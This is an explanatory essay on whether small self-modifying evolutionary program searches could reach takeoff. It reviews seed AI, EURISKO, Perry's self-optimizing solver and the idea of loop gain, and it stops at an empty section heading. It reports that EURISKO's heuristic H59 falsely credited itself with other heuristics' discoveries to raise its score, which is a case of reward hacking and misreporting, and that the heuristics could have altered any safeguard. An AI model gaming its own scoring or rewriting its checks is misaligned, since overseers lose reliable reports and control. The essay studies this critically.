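# Could small-scale evolutionary program search improve itself rapidly?

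## What is claimed about small evolutionary programs

In evolutionary program search, a computer makes many variants of a program, scores each one on a test, keeps some of the better ones and makes new variants from those. The search is itself a program, so a programmer can also use it on its own code. Since the 1980s some people have hoped, and others have feared, that a search set up this way would improve itself faster and faster, even on an ordinary computer.

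The testable claim is that an evolutionary program search that runs on modest compute and can change its own improver will enter takeoff without much more hardware or human help. The improver is the part of the system that proposes or selects changes to the programs. Takeoff is a period in which a system's abilities rise rapidly because each gain helps produce the next. Modest compute means anything from one personal computer to a small cluster, or a few thousand dollars of rented machine time. For more precise comparisons, researchers count computation in FLOP, or floating-point arithmetic operations.

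Much depends on the conditions about hardware and human help. Almost any search finds better programs when its owner buys more machines. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, excluded such gains. Under that definition, a system improves itself if it engineers a faster type of memory, but not if it buys more of the memory it already uses. Human help is harder to exclude. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, recursive improvement can run through a research arrangement of people, AI agents and automated tests, so anyone who calls the process autonomous has to specify how much the people do, and at which steps.

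Sunehag (2026) observed in *From Grind to Grasp* that advances can arrive faster because more people and machines join the effort, even while each comparable advance takes more work than the last. Rapid progress across the AI industry is therefore weak evidence about what one small program could do by itself.

### How the search works

A run starts with a population of candidate programs, usually generated at random. A fitness function scores each candidate by how close it comes to the goal. A selection rule then picks candidates to build on, and a variation operator makes new candidates from them. The cycle repeats until a candidate is good enough or the run reaches a set limit.

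Some variation operators make random edits, some apply heuristics (rules of thumb) that a programmer wrote, and some use a language model to rewrite the code. Genetic programming is the form of evolutionary program search that relies on random mutation and recombination of code.

Genetic Programming Inc., computer scientist John Koza's company, published a very small demonstration in *Example of a Run of Genetic Programming* (2003). The program searches for a formula that equals x² + x + 1 for every x between −1 and 1, using only x, constants and the four arithmetic operations. A formula's fitness is its error, measured as the area between its curve and the target curve, so lower is better and zero is perfect. In practice, the computer estimates that area from dozens or hundreds of sample points.

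The population has only four random formulas. The best is x + 1, with an error of 0.67, followed by x² + 1 with 1.0, the constant 2 with a higher error, and plain x with 2.67. Selection is random, but a formula with a lower error is more likely to leave offspring. The best formula isn't guaranteed to leave any, and the worst still can.

- **Copying.** The formula x + 1 passes through unchanged.
- **Mutation.** The computer deletes the constant 2 and grows a random piece of code in its place. The new piece is x divided by x, which equals 1 and has an error of 1.0.
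- **Crossover.** The computer swaps pieces between two parents, x + 1 and x² + 1. Written out as code, the second parent is x · x + 1. The piece x + 1 from the first parent replaces the first x in the second, which gives (x + 1) · x + 1. That multiplies out to x² + x + 1, the exact answer. The other child is plain x again.

Real runs do not typically find an exact answer after one generation. They use thousands or millions of candidate programs, and crossover produces about 90 percent of each new generation.

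The hit rate is the share of new candidates that are useful, and it depends on what counts as useful. Three of the four formulas in the second generation are new. If a useful formula has to beat everything before it, only the exact answer qualifies and the hit rate is one third. If it only has to beat the formula it came from, the mutant also qualifies and the rate is two thirds. In large searches, the hit rate largely determines how much computation is needed. If one new candidate in a million is useful, the computer has to run about a million tests to find each useful one.

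The run changed only the formulas, not the lottery, the crossover procedure or the error measure. A second run on a new problem would start with no advantage from the first.

### Better programs, better improvers and takeoff

Discussions of self-improving software often conflate three achievements. A search can improve programs, as Koza's example does. It can also improve its own improver. The third achievement, and the only one that amounts to takeoff, is an improver that keeps getting better at improving.

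Programs can improve a great deal while the search that improves them stays the same. In a 2002 mailing-list post, *Re: Seed AI milestones*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave human evolution as an example of what he called "weak" self-improvement. The human line accumulated complexity, and earlier complexity made later complexity easier to add, but natural selection kept working in the same way. Yampolskiy put genetic programming in a similar class and expected diminishing returns from it, because the easy improvements come early and later ones are rarer and smaller.

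To improve its own method, a search must be able to change some of the procedures it uses. Suppose it can change how it chooses where to cut the parents in a crossover, and it finds a version that produces useful children more often. Once the search adopts that version, it benefits from the higher success rate in every later round. A process like this, in which improvements to the search method help improve the method further, is a self-improvement loop.

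A self-improvement loop can work and still stop almost at once. Yampolskiy describes a program that optimizes other programs for speed and then optimizes its own source code. It might gain 20 percent on the first pass, 3 percent on the second and nothing a few passes later. The optimizer now runs faster, but it still applies the same list of optimizations, so it finds little that is new. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky compared a compiler that optimizes itself to buying a single bond and not reinvesting the return.

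Loop gain measures the difference by dividing the next round's improvement by this round's, when both rounds use the same resources. In Yampolskiy's illustration the loop gain is 3 divided by 20, or 0.15. If it stayed there, all the rounds after the first would together add only about 3.5 percentage points to the original 20. A loop gain of one means the same improvement in every round, and takeoff needs a loop gain that stays above one for many rounds. The choice of test affects the measured loop gain, because gains on a test with a top score of 100 percent must shrink near the top however good the improver has become.

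A system can become better at improving itself and still have a loop gain below one. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving AI agents, describes an example. MetaRSI-v1 is an AI research system that can revise its own policies for updating its data, its model and the software around the model. Its developers compared two continuations from the same starting point with the same budget. The system gained 7.2 points in the second round with a revised improver and 4.9 points without the revision. Over five rounds, the totals were 26.2 and 20.7. The revision evidently helped, although the developers separately counted the resources used to make it. But the gains shrank from round to round in both continuations, so the loop gain was below one in both. Most likely, the remaining improvements became harder faster than the improver became better.

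That comparison is close to a frozen-improver test, which compares a self-improving run with one that uses the same resources but never changes its improver. A search that passes the test has improved its improver. It may still be far from takeoff, because the test doesn't measure loop gain, which compares each round with the one before.

Recent definitions of recursive self-improvement differ on this point. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review of robot learning, reserves its highest level for systems that make greater later gains from a shared starting point, under matched budgets and independent tests. One successful revision could be enough for that. Sunehag requires each successor, generation after generation, to make a comparable further improvement with less work or a larger one with the same resources. A takeoff claim has to meet Sunehag's standard. Yampolskiy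 also described the strong form of self-improvement as open-ended, with improvements that become more substantial over time, and in 2015 knew of no working software capable of it.

### Seed AI

Early writers used the term "seed AI" for a small program that would grow by rewriting itself. Yudkowsky (1999) said in *Re: AI*, another mailing-list post, that he had invented the term. He described an AI that understands its own source code and redesigns itself to be more intelligent, then uses the added intelligence to redesign itself again. The process would end when the AI reached the limits of the available hardware or became intelligent enough to develop nanotechnology.

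In the looser, popular version described in LessWrong's wiki entry, a seed AI would probably start with minimal intelligence and "evolve" over many iterations to human level or beyond, without human intervention. Such a seed AI is hard to distinguish from a small evolutionary search applied to itself.

Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, defined a seed AI as one designed for self-understanding, self-modification and recursive self-improvement, and denied that it was a way of "bootstrapping from an unintelligent core". He argued that the approach would begin to help only when the system already had some intelligence to use, and that true recursive self-improvement would come later, after the system had achieved general intelligence and a good understanding of its own design. He described evolution as design-and-test with zero intelligence. In his account,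 it finds a thousand separate optimizations more easily than two changes that help together but do harm apart, whereas human designers routinely plan coordinated changes. He saw a modest role for directed evolution in self-contained subtasks with clear measures of performance.

So the person who coined the term argued against the claim about blind evolutionary search. His objection is strongest for genetic programming, where edits are random. It is weaker for a search that uses a language model to generate variations, since the model can propose several coordinated edits at once.

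### Why forecasters cared

The idea of runaway improvement is older than seed AI. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good's argument starts from a machine that is already superhuman, which would presumably be hard to build and hard to overlook. The mathematician John von Neumann, whom Yampolskiy quotes, had suggested that machines that build machines produce worse ones below some critical size, but that above it each can produce others more complex than itself, and the process can become explosive. He did not say where this threshold lies, but if it were low enough, a hobbyist could cross it.

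Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, expected the start of a runaway to be a surprise, perhaps even to the researchers responsible, who he imagined would protest that they were "just tweaking some parameters". Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, thought that adequate hardware for the last stage might already be in his institute's basement, might be available to rent for a few days at a couple of million dollars, or might not exist yet. Of these possibilities, only the hardware in the basement would count as modest compute. He also expected the move from well below human intelligence to well above it to be fast.

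*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) describes a common scenario from a decade or two earlier, in which a small team builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months, on very little compute. Such a rise would usually be called a "hard" takeoff, which GreaterWrong's *AI Takeoff* defines as taking minutes, days or months, compared with years or decades for a "soft" one. Both definitions assume a system that starts from some threshold such as human level, which a small evolutionary program would first have to reach.

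The small-program version was alarming because it would come without warning. Outsiders can notice the staff, money and many chips that a large project needs, but a lone programmer with a personal computer could start a takeoff without any of these, and without intending to. Rules aimed at large computing centers would not apply, and there might be no earlier, weaker version for anyone else to study.

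Few people who expected self-improving AI thought the first step would take so few resources. Yudkowsky's plan originally called for an entire AI industry, and a note added after he helped found the Singularity Institute in 2000 reduced this to a private research team. But he did think that EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat had developed between 1976 and 1983, already showed the beginnings of a seed AI.

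## EURISKO, 1976–1983

EURISKO grew out of AM, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote for his 1976 doctorate at Stanford. AM did simple mathematical research. It started with ideas from elementary set theory and defined new concepts from them, guided by about 250 hand-written heuristics. Lenat reported in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* (1977) that in one hour AM rediscovered hundreds of familiar concepts and theorems, including the natural numbers, arithmetic and the fact that every whole number splits into primes in only one way.

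AM's later discoveries were much poorer. Lenat thought this was because its heuristics suited set theory but not the new fields it had opened up, and because it had no way to write better ones. To fix this, he decided to have the program study heuristics too. If rules for finding concepts could also find better rules, the program would have a self-improvement loop. Lenat began this work in 1976 and found it much harder than he expected.

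### Units, slots and tasks

EURISKO kept its knowledge in units, which are records with named slots. A unit could describe a concept, a task, a user or a part of the program itself. In *EURISKO*, Lenat (1983) printed the unit for the energy gun, a weapon in a war game. Its slots list what kind of thing the gun is, how it attacks, who typed it in, and two scores from 0 to 1,000. The score for how useful the gun is to a ship fell from 500 to 100 because simulated battles showed that enough armor made a ship immune to it. The score for how useful the unit was to the program fell from 500 to 400 after EURISKO spent time looking for analogies with other weapons and found very little.

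Heuristics were units too, with slots for their conditions, actions and scores. A heuristic that could modify a concept could also modify another heuristic, or itself. The heuristics served as EURISKO's variation operator, so the program could change the way it made new candidates.

EURISKO ran as three nested loops, each of which selected something, executed it and reviewed the result. The outer loop chose a topic, such as number theory or games. The middle loop chose a task from that topic's agenda, a list ranked by the strength of the reasons for each task. A typical task was to find examples of prime palindromes. The inner loop picked heuristics that seemed relevant to the task and ran them until they had nothing left to do or time ran out. The review recorded how long the work took, which heuristics succeeded and what new units they created. If a task failed, EURISKO usually put it back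 on the agenda, along with other tasks that might help it succeed.

Lenat's *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (1983) describes the research method these loops were supposed to follow. The program gathers examples of a concept, looks for patterns, tests hypotheses about them, and defines new concepts that make the best hypotheses shorter to state, then starts again with those concepts. AM already worked roughly like this. For EURISKO, Lenat added two rarer steps: writing new heuristics from hindsight, and changing the representation, the set of slots in which the program stores its knowledge.

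### The Traveller fleets

EURISKO's best-known success was in Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron, a war game in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. The rules ran to more than 100 pages. Most battles needed little tactical skill, so the better fleet design usually won. A ship had about 50 parameters with roughly ten possible values each, and a fleet could contain up to 100 different ships, so no computer could have checked every combination.

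Lenat typed in 146 units that described the weapons, the types of damage and how a battle is fought. He supplied a sensible starting fleet of twenty large ships. EURISKO varied the fleet, discarded any version that broke the rules and simulated battles between the rest.

At first the changes were random. After each battle, the program listed the differences between the two fleets and proposed several general rules that would each have favored the winner. It checked these rules against earlier battles. If more than one survived, it built new fleets that each followed one rule and broke the others, and simulated battles between them. The surviving rules then limited which changes EURISKO would try next. For example, it learned that more ships and more armor were better. Over time, the program replaced random mutation with a variation operator learned from its own battles.

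Some of the strangest ideas came from accidents. One otherwise awful fleet included a tiny, very agile lifeboat that the enemy could not hit, round after round. EURISKO made it a rule that every fleet should have such a ship. It then searched for something that could destroy one, and eventually found an odd design with no armor, the slowest possible engines and a single huge weapon that was easy to aim. It also found a more general rule, to choose values that are nearly, but not quite, extreme. The final fleet had 96 of the permitted 100 ships, and 75 of them belonged to one slow, heavily armored class with large numbers of small missiles.

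Most of EURISKO's rivals at the 1981 national tournament brought about twenty big ships with one enormous gun each. In a typical first exchange, EURISKO lost 15 ships and the enemy lost five. But the enemy had fewer ships to begin with, and after five exchanges it had none left. Most opponents resigned early, and EURISKO won the tournament. The organizers then changed the rules to remove the features it had exploited. Lenat ran the program again, and a new fleet, mostly fast ships with no armor, won the 1982 tournament.

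The second win is better evidence of learning than the first. Many of the old designs had become illegal or useless, but most of the general heuristics still applied, and the "nearly extreme" rule quickly led to a key ship in the new fleet. Unlike Koza's small example of genetic programming, EURISKO carried heuristics over from one run to the next, although only to a revised version of the same game.

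Much of what EURISKO learned was about loopholes in the rules. A hit on a ship's crew cut their number to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so that the first hit still left enough crew. Lenat admitted that few of these findings would apply to real naval design.

EURISKO used a modest amount of computing. By August 1982, it had used 1,300 hours of processor time on the game, running on one or more Xerox 1100s, which were personal workstations built to run the programming language Lisp. A battle took between 2 and 30 minutes to simulate, so even if all that time had gone to simulating battles, EURISKO could have run only about 2,600 to 39,000 of them.

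Lenat's help was substantial. After about every 12 hours of machine time, usually in the morning after an overnight run, he reviewed the results, removed heuristics he considered invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those he understood and liked. At that rate, 1,300 hours would include roughly a hundred reviews. Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win and the program about 40%, and wrote that neither could have won alone. By his account, the program came up with all the innovative designs and recognized the importance of most of them, while he recognized the importance of the rest and caught errors that would have wasted much time.

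So Lenat was part of the selection rule. He reported no run in which EURISKO worked for a comparable time without his reviews, so it is hard to know how far the program could have gone by itself. He also reported no frozen-improver test, in which the changes would have stayed random throughout, so it is hard to know how much the learned rules added to plain mutation and selection.

### Mathematics, animals and chips

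In mathematics, EURISKO began with about 200 concepts from set theory and number theory, and 50 heuristics. Lenat, W. W. Bledsoe and Herbert Simon had condensed AM's heuristics into these 50, which covered most of what the originals had done. In about 500 hours, the program considered another 1,000 concepts and judged 200 of them interesting, and people who inspected them later agreed. The 200 included 11 valuable new heuristics and 7 useful new types of slot.

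One concept in five was interesting, but only about one in 90 was a valuable heuristic, or one for every 45 hours of running. The rate for heuristics is the one that matters for self-improvement, because the program used heuristics to find everything else. One of the 11 valuable heuristics was that if the program is going to use an inverse function even once, it should usually look for a fast way to compute it. EURISKO derived this from number theory, where multiplying is quick and finding every factorization of a number is slow. The rule is sensible, and Lenat thought the program would have run better with it from the start.

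EURISKO found no powerful heuristic specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat suggested that mathematicians had already explored these fields too thoroughly, or that he had organized the program's mathematical knowledge too rigidly. The first explanation would mean that the easy discoveries had run out, and the second that the program needed a better representation and failed to build one.

The clearest sign that learned heuristics can speed up a search came from a simulation of biological evolution, in which animals competed and the fittest had mutated offspring. When an improved animal had a change in one trait, EURISKO checked whether another trait had changed too. If so, it made later mutations more likely to alter both together. A single generation could then produce an animal with thicker, whiter fur, more fat and smaller ears. According to Lenat, the simulated animals progressed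 quickly under the heuristics and hardly at all under random mutation.

This partly answers Yudkowsky's objection to blind evolution. A search that learns which traits go together can make coordinated changes without understanding why they work. But Lenat gave no figures for the size of the effect and did not say whether the speed kept increasing or rose only once.

The largest effort was on three-dimensional computer chips, which took about ten times as much processor time as the fleets. EURISKO combined regions of metal and semiconductor, worked out how the result would behave and checked whether it did anything useful. It soon reinvented standard parts such as the MOSFET transistor. James Gibbons, a Stanford engineer who advised the project, decided that this description was too detailed, and the team switched to a simpler one based on paths that conduct current. Heuristics about symmetry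 then led almost immediately to a compact device that performs two logical operations at once.

About one in 500 plausible candidates was an interesting chip device. Lenat considered this a suitable level of difficulty for the program. A computer of the 1980s could not have searched far enough if the rate had been one in a billion, and nobody would have needed AI if it had been one in five. The rate also depends on human preparation, because it counts only plausible candidates, and the team had already chosen the parts, the level of description and most of the heuristics that decided what was plausible.

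### When the program worked on itself

Lenat represented about half of EURISKO's own functions as units, so the program could examine and change them. Its best-documented attempt to change its own code involved two Lisp equality tests, EQ, which is fast, and EQUAL, which is slower but recognizes more kinds of match. EURISKO collected examples, found that EQ was a special case of EQUAL, and searched its own code for places to swap them. Most swaps from EQ to EQUAL were useless and most from EQUAL to EQ caused bugs, but a few swaps improved the code.

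These improvements mostly saved time, like those in Yampolskiy's example of the self-optimizing program. Lenat concluded that large programs are so carefully balanced that a random change is far more likely to break one than to produce something new.

Attempts to change the control code went worse. Lenat had stored the select-execute-review loop, which decided what to do next, as units so that EURISKO could improve it. This helped the program explain its actions and detect infinite loops, but every attempt at self-modification produced bugs, and the loop remained as people had written it. Lenat blamed the bugs on the program's limited knowledge of programming and of how learning works.

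EURISKO did better with its heuristics. It once tried to generalize a frequently used heuristic called H12 by replacing "and" with "or" in its test for potential relevance. The new version met the test much more often but was not useful in any additional cases. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several new rules that would have prevented the mistake. One prohibited replacing "and" with "or" in the conditions of a heuristic. EURISKO tried these rules out, recorded how they performed, and made that one permanent, along with a version of another. This improved the program's ability to improve itself, but only slightly, because the new rule prevented one type of bad change and didn't help find good ones.

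One of the first heuristics that EURISKO wrote, H59, soon had nearly the highest score possible. Lenat and his colleagues were excited, but could not see why it scored so well. When they monitored it, they found that whenever the program made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, so its score came from other heuristics' work.

This problem was difficult to fix because heuristics had access to all of EURISKO's code and could have changed any safeguard. The team solved it by putting a small amount of code in a protected layer that the rest of the system could not modify. A search that can rewrite its own fitness function can raise its scores without getting better at the task, so some part of the scoring has to be protected from modification. Rising scores inside a self-modifying program are therefore poor evidence of takeoff.

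Another odd heuristic was to treat all machine-made heuristics as terrible and delete them. It was itself machine-made, and happened to be one of the first that EURISKO deleted.

### Why it stalled

EURISKO tended to slow down as it used up a subject. In one run it gave the Traveller game a separate agenda, which got shorter as the program ran out of things to try. After a few days EURISKO merged that agenda back into the one for games in general. Lenat did not publish improvement rates from one round to the next, so nobody can calculate a loop gain from his results. But he described no subject in which discoveries came faster and faster.

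Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), traced the problem to the reasons for AM's success. They concluded that AM had depended on a close fit between how it represented concepts and what they meant. AM stored each concept as a short piece of Lisp and created new concepts by editing the code. For example, the definition of a set of sets checks that something is a set and that all its members are sets. Replacing "set" with "list" gives the definition of a list of lists, which is also a sensible concept. Lisp has its roots in mathematics, so small changes to short Lisp programs often produced meaningful mathematics, and AM needed little information about what the changes meant.

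The advantage faded as AM ran. Its early definitions were a couple of lines long, but later ones, built from earlier discoveries, took up half a page. A small edit to code that long rarely produces anything useful, so AM's success rate fell.

Heuristics had this problem from the start. In early versions of EURISKO, each heuristic consisted mainly of two large blocks of code, one for its conditions and one for its actions, and some blocks were more than a page long. When Lenat let heuristics modify each other the way AM had modified concepts, the results were terrible "time after time".

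Lenat solved this by breaking the blocks into smaller pieces. Many heuristics, for instance, finished by printing a message. He created a slot for the print commands, moved them into it and left out the details they had in common. After many such changes, the average piece of code had shrunk from 60 lines to 3. Each slot now held a short piece of a known type, and simple edits began to produce a high proportion of useful heuristics again.

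This is strong evidence that representation matters, but much of the improvement came from Lenat and his colleagues, who repeatedly redesigned EURISKO's language over the roughly six years in which the hit rate recovered. The program also contributed. When its chip designs grew to include dozens or hundreds of parts, it replaced the overloaded "parts" slot with separate slots for gates, wires and other components. Lenat considered this one of the most important things EURISKO could do in the long term, but it happened rarely. A self-improving program would have to restructure its own language each time it outgrew the old one, and EURISKO did so too rarely to manage without people.

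Ken Haase, a researcher at MIT, thought the fit between Lisp and mathematics was only part of the explanation. He had spent some hours using EURISKO at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto and was building his own version, called Cyrano. In *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1986), he pointed out that multiplication was only one edit away from the concepts AM started with, and that the operation that lists a number's divisors was only five edits away. An exhaustive search would eventually have reached both. Unlike an exhaustive search, AM could define new concepts along the way, such as numbers and primes, and use them to decide where to look next.

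For that to continue, the program must be able to use its new concepts to make further discoveries. Haase's main example of a failure was CANONIZE, the heuristic that gave AM its concept of numbers. AM had generalized a test for whether two lists were equal into a test for whether they were the same length. CANONIZE searched for a way to transform lists so that any two of the same length would become equal, and found that replacing every item with the symbol T would work. A list of three Ts could then stand for the number 3, and Lenat named the new concept "numbers".

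This was AM's most important step, and AM could not repeat it. The CANONIZE heuristic recognized only a few simple changes to lists, such as reordering, adding or deleting items. It no longer applied once AM had moved on to numbers, which have no such structure. Haase (1987) observed in a second paper, *Discovery Systems*, that AM used CANONIZE only once.

Feeding discoveries back in also makes the search much larger. Haase noted that the number of possible concepts grows exponentially with the number of rounds. Suppose a program has 200 concepts and one operation that combines any two of them. The first round offers 40,000 combinations. If the program kept them all, the second round would offer about 1.6 billion. Better heuristics have to save more work than the larger search adds, or discoveries will slow down even while the heuristics improve.

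Lenat had hoped to keep new concepts usable by having heuristics continually repair other heuristics. Haase judged that this had largely failed. In his view, EURISKO had ended up relying on general-purpose heuristics that worked in many fields, and he built similar ones into Cyrano from the beginning. He still thought that any discovery program would eventually have to modify its own search methods, because the old methods become less effective as the number of concepts grows. He therefore took EURISKO's results as an argument for better-designed self-modification.

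### Doubts about the results

Other researchers had trouble checking Lenat's claims. Haase's first version of Cyrano closely followed the published descriptions of AM but reproduced only about half of what AM had reportedly achieved. This suggests the method was real, although Haase did not report matching EURISKO's wins or its new heuristics. In a 1987 online post, the computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a success because it had done interesting and novel things, but a "methodological failure" because nobody had run follow-up studies of why it succeeded and failed. Haase credited Lenat with returning to a celebrated program to try to explain its problems, which he thought was unusual for an AI researcher. But Lenat drew his explanations from the same experiences they were meant to explain, and he admitted that the reasoning was circular until someone tested it on new subjects.

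Accounts of the Traveller win also tended to give the program more credit than Lenat did. The journalist George Johnson wrote that EURISKO designed its fleet from principles it had discovered itself, "with some help from its inventor", but Lenat had claimed more than half the credit for himself.

EURISKO's win may have depended more on the game than on the program. *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques*, an online post, suggested that any program able to simulate enough battles would probably have found a winning fleet, and proposed trying ordinary machine learning and genetic programming. If a standard method also won, EURISKO's ability to modify heuristics would not have been essential. The post also presented this as safer than rebuilding EURISKO, which Yudkowsky had warned against.

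Nobody in the discussion reported running the test. One participant posted the full list of ships, but others pointed out that the tournament no longer seemed to exist and that a fair test would also need the rival fleets. Some doubted that EURISKO deserved even 40 percent of the credit, since Lenat had a reason to promote his software. Another commenter thought most entrants had approached the tournament as role-players, while Lenat was simply trying to win.

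Lenat's own paper contains evidence on both sides. The game's designers had used linear programming, a standard mathematical method for finding the best mix of quantities, and had concluded that about twenty huge ships would be best. EURISKO clearly beat that answer. But linear programming is very different from simulating battles and keeping the winners, so its failure does not show that a simple evolutionary search would have failed. The runner-up in 1981 is more telling evidence. Its fleet was similar but less extreme, with heavy armor and few large weapons, and presumably a person designed it without EURISKO. A good human player could apparently find the main idea, and the program pushed it further.

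### The recovered source code

For decades, outsiders could not examine EURISKO because Lenat kept the source code to himself, and he later said that he no longer had a copy. In November 2023, a programmer who uses the name White_Flame searched online for the AM file names given in Lenat's thesis, which led to SAILDART, a public archive of files from Stanford's AI laboratory. As White_Flame explained in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, Lenat's files had been behind a password until his death. They included AM, EURISKO and material related to Traveller.

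Another programmer, seveno4, then got EURISKO running in Medley, a modern version of the Lisp system it was written for, "with almost no changes". seveno4's repository, *EURISKO*, contains instructions for compiling, starting and stopping the program, but no reports of discoveries or of attempts to design a fleet. The reruns therefore show that the surviving code works, but do not yet confirm any of Lenat's results.

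A log in the same archive (Lenat 1981) records a run on March 24 of that year, before Lenat had typed in the Traveller weapons. EURISKO begins by collecting 200 perfect squares, 78 primes and 200 even numbers. It then takes H1, a heuristic for finding more specialized versions of actions that are only occasionally useful, and applies it to H1 itself. It rates some specialized versions of H1 as valuable but more than four-fifths as trash, and sets out to make more specialized versions.

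It does this by choosing slots at random and editing them. One new version of H1 has a score of 535, compared with 711 for the original. In another, the program has deleted words from the English description, which now reads "IF results only occasionally creating specializations of f". EURISKO next makes eleven versions of H5, the heuristic responsible for these random edits. One of them behaves differently because a condition that allowed up to seven similar tasks on the agenda now requires exactly seven. Two others are identical to each other and differ from the original only in a number that controls a printed message. Repeated messages in the log suggest that a few of the new versions ran alongside the original and did much the same job. EURISKO looked for a use for most of the others and recorded none.

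When someone interrupted the run at task 188, EURISKO had created 25 new units in this way, 17 of them versions of H1 and H5. The program could freely rewrite the rules it used for rewriting, but in this run it mostly produced copies with trivial differences. This was a single short test, recorded more than a year before Lenat finished his paper, so it cannot show how the program performed at its best. The code is now available, so someone could run a frozen-improver test on EURISKO, but neither White_Flame nor seveno4 describes having tried it.

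## Early programs that tried to improve their own improver

EURISKO changed its own heuristics, but Lenat never measured how good the program was at improving itself. R. Michael Perry, a doctoral student at the University of Colorado, built a program around such a measure. It gave altered versions of itself an "IQ" score and searched for one that scored higher.

Perry had the idea of snowballing self-improvement in high school, around 1965, and later learned that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had described much the same thing in 1968. He enrolled at Colorado in 1976 to work on it and finished his thesis, *Toward Self-Optimization of Machine Intelligence*, in 1984. The work earned him a doctorate but did not produce the superhuman machine intelligence he wanted. He looked back on the project in 1999 in *Cryonics*, the magazine of the Alcor Foundation.

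### Perry's self-optimizing solver

Perry first needed a way to treat "find a better problem solver" as an ordinary problem. He chose a format that gave credit for partial success, unlike theorem proving, where a failed attempt may produce nothing useful. Each problem had four parts: a starting object, a program that made new objects from it, a program that put an object into finished form, and a program that rated the result between 0 and 1. The program that made new objects repeatedly gave the solver a menu of choices. A smarter solver would choose better and reach highly rated results sooner.

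The solver could then work on itself, starting from its own code and producing versions with different mixes of heuristics. It rated each version by its average result on a set of computer-generated problems. Longer tests gave more reliable scores but left time to try fewer versions. Perry proved that, with unlimited time, the solvers would approach the best possible score, but the proof does not establish how quickly.

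Hal Finney, who summarized the project on the Extropians mailing list, called the two copies the "doctor" and the "patient". The doctor altered the patient, tested it and used the score to decide what to alter next. When the round ended, the improved patient's code replaced the doctor's, and the new doctor began altering a copy of itself. This was a complete self-improvement loop, because whatever made the patient a better problem solver should also have made it a better doctor.

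Perry wrote much of the program in Lisp and ran it on a VAX 11-780, a common minicomputer of the time. The main run took about 90 minutes. The solver produced a version of itself with a higher score, and that version could produce another. After two or three rounds, the latest solver could not improve itself further in the time allowed. Perry described the final version as "very far from spectacular" and was sure it had no practical value.

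To check whether the higher scores meant anything, Perry used the traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. He had kept it out of the "IQ" test so that the check would be independent, although Finney's summary treats it as part of the test. When the original solver and an improved one took the same number of steps, the improved one usually found a shorter route, but its steps could take more machine time. Given equal machine time, it was clearly better only when both solvers started from a naive heuristic rather than a more advanced one. So some of the improvement carried over to a new problem, but part of it apparently came from doing more computation in each step.

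### Why it stopped

*Mike Perry's work on self-improving AI* (Finney, 1999) offers two explanations. One is that the solver had reached a local optimum, a design that none of its available changes could improve, even though much better designs existed. People can easily see when a simple program is stuck this way. Finney thought they would find it much harder with a system as intelligent as themselves, so nobody could be sure that a more advanced self-improver would escape.

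His other explanation was that the difficulty of improving the solver grew faster than its ability, because each improvement also left the next doctor a more complicated program to work on. Finney proposed a ratio, "intelligence gain", which divides the increase in ability by the increase in complexity. If the only way to make a program X percent smarter is to make it 2X percent more complicated, the ratio is 0.5, and self-improvement soon slows to a stop. If a program can become 50 percent smarter while becoming only 25 percent more complicated, the ratio is 2, and each step makes a larger one possible.

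Finney's ratio compares two changes within one round, while loop gain compares one round with the next. The two are connected if we assume that the size of each improvement is proportional to the solver's ability divided by its complexity. In Finney's favorable case, ability rises by 50 percent and complexity by 25 percent, so the quotient rises to 1.2 times its previous value and the next improvement is 20 percent larger. If the same gain in ability doubled the complexity, the quotient would fall to 0.75 times its previous value, and the next improvement would be a quarter smaller. Finney also pointed out that the ratio could change. A program might improve quickly for a while and then reach a stage where every gain in ability required too much added complexity.

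On that assumption, rising complexity would make the gains shrink gradually, while a local optimum would end them however long the program ran. Perry's program stopped early, which looks more like a local optimum, but each round had a time limit, so a longer run might have found further improvements. Perry's article gives no scores for the separate rounds and no measure of the solver's complexity, so we can't tell from it which explanation is right. The traveling salesman results suggest that the improved solver needed more computation, although Finney was concerned with how hard it was to understand.

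Yudkowsky replied the same day that both explanations were too elaborate for such a simple program. He thought Perry's heuristics had run out of improvements to find, like the fixed list of optimizations in Yampolskiy's example, so a faster version would only have produced the same results sooner. He contrasted this with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, where he thought extra speed changed the kind of thinking that took place. He also thought the doctor and the patient were too similar, and both too simple.

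Two days later, Yudkowsky added that a system unable to notice a local optimum and think its way out probably couldn't understand its own design. Noticing one is fairly easy, since even a simple program can record that none of its changes helped. But escaping it requires a different kind of change, which Yudkowsky said a program with a few fixed heuristics had no way to produce.

His claim about speed was testable. By Perry's figures, his 1999 desktop PC was at least 10,000 times as fast as the VAX, so it could have repeated the 90-minute run in about half a second. If the loop continued well past the third round when given the full 90 minutes on the PC, the time limit would have been the main obstacle. If it stopped at the same place, Yudkowsky's explanation would be more plausible. Perry ended his article by promising to find out what a faster computer would do.

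By then Perry had also found a weakness in his original snowball argument. Suppose a solver called Pete spends 24 hours improving itself and becomes a smarter solver called Joe. If both then face a problem that takes a month, Joe's advantage is small, because Pete can spend the first day turning itself into Joe and finish about a day later. Perry concluded that there was a limit on how quickly self-improvement could raise a solver's ability.

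The argument limits Joe's lead over Pete, not how fast either can improve. If one day of self-improvement made Joe superhuman, it would make Pete superhuman a day later. Perry's argument is more informative about the starting program, which must already be able to find every later improvement if it is to make them without outside help. He still considered self-improvement useful, but expected a program like his to need considerable outside coaching before it could deal with real problems.

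### Learning how to learn

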